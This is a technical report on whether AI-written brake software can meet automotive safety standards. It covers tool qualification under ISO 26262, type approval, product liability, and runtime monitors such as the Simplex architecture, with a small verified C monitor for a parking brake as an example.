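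IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard that ISO 26262 adapts, recommends formal proof at safety integrity levels (SIL) 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4, the highest level. A company that omits a highly recommended method must explain why. Engineers usually compare ASIL D with SIL 3, although no exact conversion exists, so this standard would not make formal proof compulsory for brakes either.

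Some safety engineers doubt that AI-written code can comply with any of these standards. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Ellims, 2025) quotes a July 2025 message from Ladkin, who worked with Littlewood on the statistics of failure-free operation. Ladkin's quick answer to whether code "developed" by a language model can meet DO-178C, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 is "no". IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements for software, and nobody would accept a model's own assurance that it had met them.

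This is a good argument against letting a model do the whole job. It is weaker when a model writes only the C code and the company's engineers write the requirements, do the checks and sign the documents. In that case, the standard's rules on software tools matter more.

### When a tool needs to be qualified

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each tool they use, from compilers to test programs, in three steps:

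1. They ask whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the safety-related software or fail to detect one. If this is impossible, the tool impact is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2.
2. They ask how likely they are to prevent or notice the malfunction. High confidence gives a tool error detection rating of TD1, medium confidence gives TD2, and anything less gives TD3.
3. They combine the two ratings into a tool confidence level (TCL). Any tool with TI1 or TD1 gets TCL1. A tool with TI2 gets TCL2 if its detection rating is TD2, and TCL3 if it is TD3.

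A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means engineers need more evidence that the tool is reliable, despite what the name suggests. They can use a TCL1 tool without qualifying it, but they must qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, which means documenting why they can rely on it for its intended purpose.

Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes four ways to qualify a software tool. A company can point to successful use of the tool in comparable projects, assess how the supplier developed it, test it against its own requirements, or choose one that the supplier developed to a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool in an ASIL D project, ISO 26262 highly recommends only the last two.

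The ratings depend on both the tool and how a team uses it. In an example from Ansys, a code generator whose output nobody checks gets TCL3. The other ratings below come from applying the same rules to a language model, and an assessor could dispute them.

| Use | Tool impact | Error detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generator, output unchecked | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Language model writes brake code, output unchecked | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
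| Language model writes code and its own tests | TI2 | TD3, or TD2 at best | TCL3 or TCL2 |
| Language model writes code; engineers review, test and prove it against their own contract | TI2 | TD1, if the contract covers the dangerous errors | TCL1 |

A carmaker can therefore use an unqualified language model at ASIL D if it has good reason to believe that its checks will catch the model's mistakes. A commenter on Iskande's article similarly says that engineers can validate a tool's output instead of the tool, and reports an effort to make this option more explicit in the next edition of IEC 61508. DO-178C likewise requires a tool to be qualified only if engineers rely on its output without verifying it.

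The high confidence that TD1 requires is hard to justify. Tests with full MC/DC coverage did not expose the counter fault in the example parking brake module, and hardly anyone has measured how many faults in AI-written code human reviewers catch. A proof is stronger evidence, so it could become the easiest way to justify using an unqualified model, even though the standard does not require it. The proof tool then needs its own rating, since it could fail to detect an error. NVIDIA relies on AdaCore, which supplies its proof tool, to qualify the tools that need qualification for ASIL D.

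### Could a company qualify a language model?

Qualifying the model itself would be much harder. A record of successful use is weak evidence if the model changes. Slides on qualifying compilers from the LLVM compiler project (2025) list the tool's version, its known issues and the highest ASIL it may be used for among the things a company has to establish. A supplier may change or withdraw a language model accessed over the internet when it releases a new one. A carmaker could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers and keeping that version for years, but it would miss later improvements.

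A compiler can be tested against a specification that determines which machine code is right for a given program, but nobody has written one for the model that determines which C program is right for every possible request in ordinary language. A company could narrow the task, for example to writing parking brake modules from requirements in a fixed format, and check a sample of the results. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one module in 1,000 is faulty, it would have to check about 3,000 modules and find no faults. It would have to repeat this for each new version of the model, and one faulty module in 1,000 would still be too many for brake software that nobody checked further.

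The consultancy LHP treats the whole AI workflow, including the prompts and checks, as a tool. It advises engineers to record the model and prompt behind each AI-written file, and would exclude files without this record from the safety case even if they are correct. It also varies the permitted uses by ASIL. Some uses require only the record, while others aren't allowed until the company has qualified the workflow at TCL3. If a model turns out to make a systematic mistake, the records let the company find every module that model wrote, though they don't make the code itself safer.

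A conventional code generator is easier to qualify because it has an exact input language and fixed rules. Ansys' generator converts diagrams in the Scade language into C, and the inspection company TÜV SÜD has certified it. Once engineers have checked the diagram, they don't have to review the C code or compare its behaviour with the diagram's. Ansys promises large savings from this, but it has a commercial interest in the claim.

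Engineers still have to do all of these checks when a language model has a TCL1 rating, because the rating depends on them. The model does save them the time of writing the code. A carmaker could also have a language model draft the diagram and a qualified generator translate it into code. Engineers would still have to verify the diagram, but not the translation.

### Why the standards for AI leave a gap

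ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document for carmakers, covers AI that runs inside the vehicle, such as a neural network that recognizes pedestrians in camera images. It "does not provide specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods" (ISO, 2024). If a language model writes a brake module, the module is ordinary C code with no AI in it, so ISO 26262 and its rules on tools still apply.

An international technical report from the same year comes closer. The report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024* (2024), notes that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It has separate usage levels for AI that engineers use only during development, and it sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional checks, and nobody yet knows of adequate methods for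 Class III. The report says deep learning models are more likely to fall in Class II or III. It does not rate a language model that writes C code, but engineers could argue for Class II because they can check the code with established methods.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series still in draft in June 2026, will give more specific guidance. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series' scope includes the use of AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, cites an appendix in the draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on Part 3, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026.

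### Proposals and industry practice

In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, Slotosch (2025) proposes automating most of the software work under ISO 26262. AI tools would design the architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews. Slotosch would classify each tool and check its results with established methods such as static analysis and code coverage, so that people would rarely need to step in. Slotosch, a co-founder of Validas, which sells tool qualification, calls the idea primarily theoretical.

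The proposal makes sense for documents and routine checks, but if the AI tools misread a requirement in both the code and the tests, static analysis and test coverage would not reveal the mistake. For brakes, someone outside the chain of AI tools has to set the requirement the code must meet.

In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) take a more cautious view. They sort uses of language models by how independently the model works, how much damage a mistake could do, and how easily people can inspect the result. They expect substantial benefits, but also significant risk if companies use the models without safeguards. They warn against both rejecting the tools without good reason and relying on them too much. By their criteria, a short brake module is a high-impact use, but people can inspect it closely, while 100,000 lines of code delivered at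 once would be much harder to inspect.

Carmakers have published little about using AI to write safety-related code. A widely shared story from mid-2026 concerns Ford's use of AI in design and quality control. Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars* reports that the company hired, promoted or brought back more than 350 engineers after relying too heavily on AI. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, explained that many experienced employees had left before their knowledge could be added to the AI systems. The report illustrates the risk of losing experts, but it doesn't mention AI-written control code, so it isn't evidence about AI-written brake software.

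Ford still uses AI to test its software. It runs more than 100,000 AI-powered tests and repeats them after late changes, which helps catch new faults in old functions. Even if those tests were a random sample of real use and all of them passed, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than one use in about 33,000 fails. Ford has also set up a 40-person software quality team, and Poon rejects the consumer electronics habit of "move fast and fix later".

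### What type approval adds

ISO 26262 is voluntary, but in Europe and many other countries a carmaker can't sell a car until an authority has approved its brakes under UN rules. Regulation 13-H covers passenger cars, and Regulation 13 covers trucks and buses. Some of their requirements apply directly to software. Under the EUR-Lex text of Regulation 13-H, a failure in a parking brake's electric transmission must not make the brake move unintentionally. After an electrical fault in the switch or its wiring, the driver must still be able to hold the loaded car on an 8 percent slope, or the brake must apply itself once the car has stopped. In service brakes with electronic control, a signal failure of under 40 milliseconds must have no noticeable effect. A module that runs every 10 milliseconds is called four times in 40 milliseconds, so the software has to tolerate several missing or wrong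 values in a row.

Both regulations also have an annex on the safety of complex electronic control systems, numbered 8 in Regulation 13-H and 18 in Regulation 13. UNECE says the purpose of an annex with the same title in its motorcycle brake rules is to set requirements for documentation, fault strategy and verification. The annex in Regulations 13 and 13-H requires the manufacturer to explain what the system does when a part fails, but it sets no failure rate and doesn't require a proof. Ellims finds that the documents it requires correspond closely to those engineers produce under ISO 26262.

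Since manufacturers have to identify their design methods and tools, a carmaker would probably have to name any language model that wrote its brake code. An authority could then ask how the carmaker checked the code. The authority would be unlikely to find a fault like Volvo's on its own, because its tests cover only a few situations. The United States doesn't require approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates if defects appear later.

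### Who is liable when the code fails

In the EU, the carmaker is liable for injuries that a defective car causes, even if the company was not careless. A new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while rules from 1985 still cover earlier ones. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. If a supplier's faulty brake module makes a car defective, an injured person can claim against the supplier as well as the carmaker. The carmaker is also liable for faults it introduces later through updates under its control, as in Volvo's 2025 recall.

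The directive has no exception for AI-written code, so a carmaker can't escape a claim by blaming the language model. It is less clear whether the model's developer would also be liable, because the developer supplied a tool, not a part of the car, and the carmaker or supplier chose to install the code. The carmaker could try to recover its costs from the developer, but the outcome would depend on their contract, and standard terms for AI services usually limit such claims. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal for liability rules on AI.

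Injured people still have to show that the car was defective and that the defect caused their injury, which is hard when they can't see the software. The new directive lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume one if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. Requirements, test results, contracts and records of prompts could all become evidence.

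A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may exclude this defence. If an expert can show in court that a standard proof tool finds the fault in seconds, the carmaker will struggle to argue that it was undiscoverable, even though ISO 26262 only recommended formal verification.

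In the United States, state law governs most injury claims, and the jury in the Toyota case heard experts argue over the source code. Federal law makes the manufacturer responsible for recalling cars with defective original equipment, whether its own engineers, a supplier or a language model wrote the software.

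## Monitors and backups that limit faulty code

Engineers can leave the AI-written part of a brake program unproved if they add a runtime monitor so that this part cannot cause an accident alone. The monitor is a separate, much smaller program or circuit that checks each command before it reaches the motor or the valves, and overrides any command that breaks a safety limit. The engineers then need to prove only the monitor.

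### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to install new control software in factories and defence systems without stopping them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In an electric car, the complex controller might blend motor and hydraulic braking to recover as much energy as possible. The simple one would ignore the motor and pass the driver's demand straight to the hydraulic brakes.

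Engineers more often ran identical copies of a program on several computers and used the majority output. Sha and colleagues objected that identical copies all contain the same programming errors. Upgrades are also a problem, because if engineers upgrade one copy of three, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, a new bug in both can determine the output. The two controllers in Simplex can behave differently as long as both meet the safety requirement, much as an oxygen mask keeps airline passengers alive without doing everything the cabin's air system does.

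Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarizes a later paper by Sha, which concludes that a simple, reliable core matters more than how different the programs are. Such a core may avoid the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson found, because their programmers all had to solve the same hard problem, while the safe controller only has to solve an easier one.

The monitor has to switch early enough. In an example from Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. If the backup brakes at a m/s² after a delay of t seconds, it must take over when the gap to a stationary obstacle is still at least

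v · t + v² / 2a

A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour needs 54 metres to stop if the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and then slow it at 8 m/s². A backup that brakes half as hard would have to take over 102 metres before the stopping point, which leaves the main controller less freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to reduce this restriction by choosing among several backups for mobile robots. Their design stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

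### Three levels in engine control

Carmakers already use a similar design for engines. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), Audi, BMW, Porsche, VW and Daimler compared their monitoring systems, found them nearly the same and agreed on a common one. It has three levels:

1. The normal engine software reads the accelerator pedal and sets the throttle.
2. A separate calculation works out the most torque the driver could be asking for and compares it with the torque the engine is producing. If the driver's foot is off the pedal and the engine is producing 150 newton metres, this level cuts the power to the throttle, and a spring closes it.
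3. A separate chip checks the processor by sending it questions. If the right answer doesn't come back in time, the chip shuts off the throttle itself.

The third level is needed because a faulty processor cannot reliably check itself. A simple "still alive" signal might continue after the important part of the program has stopped. The watchdog chip in *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) therefore also checks that the program passes certain points on time. Barr's testimony against Toyota described the opposite arrangement, in which the task that set the throttle also ran some of the safeguards.

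An even simpler monitor, the brake-throttle override, cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake and the accelerator together. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012) proposed requiring it, but Automotive Fleet reports that the agency dropped the plan because every 2018 passenger vehicle already had the override.

### A monitor for the parking brake

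*EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's introduction, suggests that the same principles apply to other control units. For the parking brake, a monitor could sit between the AI-written module and the motor. The monitor would receive the module's command but read the ignition, brake switch, brake pedal and vehicle movement from its own inputs.

```c
#define MAX_RUN 250                 /* 250 cycles = 2.5 seconds */
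static bool may_open = false;       /* driver has asked for release */
static int  last = OFF;             /* module's previous command */
static int  run = 0;                /* cycles in one direction */

int guard(int cmd, bool ignition, bool pull, bool push,
          bool pedal, bool still)
{
    if (!ignition || pull) may_open = false;
    else if (push && pedal) may_open = true;

    if (cmd != last) run = 0;
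    last = cmd;

    if (cmd == OPEN && !may_open) return OFF;
    if (cmd == CLAMP && !still) return OFF;
    if (cmd != OPEN && cmd != CLAMP) return OFF;
    if (run == MAX_RUN) return OFF;
    run = run + 1;
    return cmd;
}
```

The monitor lets the brake release only after the driver has pushed the switch while pressing the brake pedal, so one stuck contact can't release it. The permission lasts until the driver pulls the switch or turns off the ignition, because releasing the brake takes longer than pushing the switch. A production version would also have to allow automatic release when the driver presses the accelerator to drive off.

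The module times out after 2 seconds of clamping, so the monitor's 2.5-second limit matters only if the module fails. The monitor restarts its count whenever the command changes. Otherwise, it would block the parking brake at the end of every journey, because the module commands `OPEN` throughout the drive, which would use up the limit.

These checks can only stop the motor, so they don't help in the cold-morning case, where the module stopped it too early. A third check therefore has to start once the motor has stopped. If the wheels turn while the car is parked, the monitor applies the hydraulic brakes and sounds an alarm. If the wheel sensors give 48 pulses per turn and the tyre is 2 metres around, two pulses mean 8 centimetres of movement, which takes 0.4 seconds on a 10 percent slope. If the hydraulic pressure needs another 0.3 seconds to build up, the car rolls about 25 centimetres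 in total. The monitor would have to stay on for several minutes after the driver leaves to catch a brake that loosens as its discs cool.

### Proving the monitor

Three lines of ACSL state the most important guarantees of `guard`:

```c
ensures \result == OPEN ==> ignition && !pull;
ensures may_open && !\old(may_open) ==> push && pedal;
ensures \result == CLAMP ==> still;
```

Each can be proved from a single call, without an invariant or a ghost variable. Only the time limit needs an invariant, like the one for `count` in the module itself. Scania's researchers needed two weeks for 88 lines, so at their rate the monitor's 18 lines would take about two days. A computer could also test the function completely, because its inputs and stored values have about 257,000 combinations if all invalid commands count as one value.

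The proof also stays valid when a language model rewrites the module, because it does not depend on what commands the monitor receives. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main advantages of such designs but warn that a monitor does not replace confidence in the main controller. A module that never clamped the brake would still satisfy all three guarantees above.

### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

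ISO 26262 lets engineers split a safety requirement between two independent parts and develop one or both to a lower ASIL. If ordinary quality management (QM) counts as zero, A as one, and so on up to D as four, the levels of the two parts must add up to the original level. *ASIL Decomposition* gives B plus B and C plus A as common ways to split ASIL D. The standard also allows D plus QM, which suits this design because the engineers develop the monitor to ASIL D and the AI-written module needs only ordinary quality management for that requirement.

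Engineers can split a requirement between two parts only if each part can meet it by itself. The monitor can prevent an unintended release by itself, so that requirement can be split. It cannot clamp the brake, so the requirement to clamp when the driver asks stays at its original level unless something else can hold the car. Splitting a requirement does not change the target for random hardware failures.

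Testing the module and monitor separately is much more practical than testing the whole system. Suppose the module commands a wrong release at most once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor misses at most one wrong command in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the brake releases wrongly at most once in 100 million hours, the benchmark for ASIL D. To show both figures with 99 percent confidence, engineers would need to run the module for 460,000 hours without a failure, which would take 192 days on 100 test rigs, and have the monitor block about 4,600 wrong commands without a miss. Testing the whole system directly would take one vehicle 52,500 years.

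The saving depends on the monitor being independent of the software it checks. If one wrong release in 100 comes from a mistake that the monitor shares, the failure rate is eleven times the benchmark, which tests this short would not reveal. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both parts keep the original ASIL if they are not sufficiently independent.

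### What independence demands

If the AI-written program and its monitor share a processor, the program can disable the monitor without sending it a wrong command. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry association, describes three ways this can happen.

An AI-written line that writes past the end of a list could overwrite nearby memory and change the variable `may_open` to true. A memory protection unit, a part of the processor that blocks writes to another program's data, prevents this, and ZVEI considers it typically necessary at ASIL C and D. Engineers can also store each important value twice, once with every bit flipped, and compare the copies to detect corruption.

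An endless loop in the module could also disrupt timing and keep the monitor from running at all, so a separate timer or chip has to detect the fault and cut the motor's power. The programs can interfere through communication too, for example if the monitor's speed signal passes through unproved code on its way from the sensor. A plausibility check would catch some errors, such as a speed that drops from 80 kilometres per hour to zero in 10 milliseconds.

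ZVEI warns that the separation makes the design more complex and can slow the software. The alternative is to develop everything on the ECU to the highest ASIL, so the AI-written code would again have to meet ASIL D.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that drawing the monitor as a separate box doesn't make it independent. Engineers have to check whether it shares sensors or power supplies with the software it monitors. A dip in battery voltage could reset both programs in the middle of a brake release. The monitor also needs its own transistor to cut the motor current, because a faulty module might not respond to a request to stop.

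If one language model writes both the module and its monitor from the same sentence, both may contain the same misreading. For example, if both programs took locked wheels on ice as a sign that the car had stopped, the monitor would let the module's `CLAMP` command through. A person who knows brakes should write the monitor's requirements without seeing the module, and should derive `still` from an acceleration sensor as well as the wheels.

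### Fallback brakes

A monitor also needs a working brake to fall back on. UNECE requires that after one failure of the service brakes, the driver can still stop the car within a reasonable distance with the same pedal. In a conventional car, the driver's leg can supply the force. If the brakes depend entirely on stored energy, the car usually needs two completely independent reserves, each with its own connection to the brakes, but two reserves don't help if the same faulty program controls both.

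Software can also defeat a hydraulic fallback. The anti-lock valves sit between the pedal and the wheels, and in General Motors' recalled Lyriqs the software released the brake pressure while the driver was pressing the pedal. In most designs, these valves reconnect the pedal to the wheels when they lose power, so a monitor could restore braking by cutting their power. The wheels might then lock on a slippery road, but that is usually better than no braking.

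The parking brake can serve as an emergency brake, since UNECE requires that the driver be able to operate it while the car is moving. The regulation allows the parking brake control to apply the service brakes in that case. CLEPA and OICA's *UN R13* (2026), a proposal from the associations of suppliers and carmakers, would clarify that an electronic parking brake switch is acceptable for this purpose under the rules for trucks and buses. Using the service brakes gives a more controlled stop than clamping the rear wheels, but the driver's second control then relies on the same hydraulic system as the first.

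A backup can also fail months before anyone needs it. UNECE therefore doesn't let manufacturers meet its main backup requirements with an automatic device that works only in an emergency and could fail unnoticed. A parking brake monitor could test itself at every start, with the motor disconnected, by sending itself a forbidden release command and checking that it blocks the command.

### Evidence from aircraft and vehicles

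The monitor with the best service record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter jets, which continuously predicts the aircraft's path. According to the U.S. Air Force, when this path touches the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and the aircraft fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

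Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The rescues show that a monitor can save lives even when the main controller, here a person, has failed completely. Calculating the system's failure rate would also require the number of flight hours, missed crashes and needless pull-ups.

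*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a test with AI as the main controller. Engineers at Collins Aerospace used only morning images to train a neural network to steer a taxiing aircraft, then ran it in the afternoon. Monitors estimated the aircraft's position using satellite navigation, motion sensors and a conventional image-processing program, and slowed or stopped the aircraft to keep it from leaving the runway. Slowing down first gave the network time to recover and avoided some unnecessary stops.

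*Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020) applied the idea to emergency braking. The braking program ran on an ordinary microcontroller, a separate chip monitored it, and a computer simulated the car. One rule required the collision warning to be on whenever the emergency brake was active. The experiment shows that the arrangement is practical but gives little evidence of how often it would fail on the road.

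### Moving cars and false alarms

A car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour in heavy traffic may have no fallback as safe as stopping a taxiing aircraft or pulling up an F-16 that is heading for the ground. If a monitor finds a fault in the braking software, either releasing the brakes or braking hard could cause a crash. The best fallback is usually a second brake controller that follows the pedal. Self-driving vehicles need more than this. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes several layers of monitors that check the vehicle's computers and one another. Cofer asks whether monitors and backups for such systems can be simpler than the software they protect. They can be for a parking brake, but a monitor that judges whether emergency braking is justified needs to recognize obstacles itself.

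A monitor that can apply the brakes creates a new hazard because it can also apply them by mistake, and UNECE rules do not allow an electronic malfunction to apply the brakes against the driver's intentions. Suppose a monitor checks the sensors 360,000 times an hour and noise triggers a false alarm once in a billion checks. A million cars driven for an hour a day would then brake for no reason 360 times a day. Waiting for ten bad readings in a row would prevent many of these false alarms, but it takes a tenth of a second, in which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 2.8 metres. The wait would also not prevent false alarms from bumps, which can disturb a sensor for longer than that.

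Blocking commands is safer but can still cause harm. If a faulty sensor shows movement in a stationary car, the parking brake monitor will block the command to clamp, so it has to warn the driver before they get out. A false alarm that keeps the brake from releasing is only a nuisance.

### Which real failures a monitor could have caught

| Failure | Possible check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
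| Volvo: no braking after a long coast | Driver presses the pedal but pressure does not rise | Caught, if the monitor can open a direct hydraulic path |
| GM Lyriq: anti-lock software keeps releasing pressure | Pressure stays low for half a second at low speed | Probably caught, but a long release may be right on ice |
| GM pickups: warning light goes out after a restart | Monitor keeps its own record of the fault | Caught only if someone specified this check |
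| GM brake boosters: broken spindle | Booster position does not match the pedal | Detected, but the driver has to press harder |
| Ford: transmission does not lock in Park | Park not reached within 2.9 seconds | Detected by the existing check |

The Volvo case is the strongest argument for monitors. A test could find the fault only if it included a long downhill coast in one driving mode. The check in the table works without data on hills or driving modes, and could respond within a few tenths of a second of the driver pressing the pedal. The monitor would have worked only if the faulty software update had left it unchanged.

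In Ford's case, detecting the fault was not enough. In October 2025, engineers triggered the fault in a vehicle to see when the parking brake or service brakes would hold the vehicle. According to Ford's recall report to NHTSA, the test made them confident that a car was unlikely to roll. Ford still approved a recall two months later because the parking brake could have its own fault.
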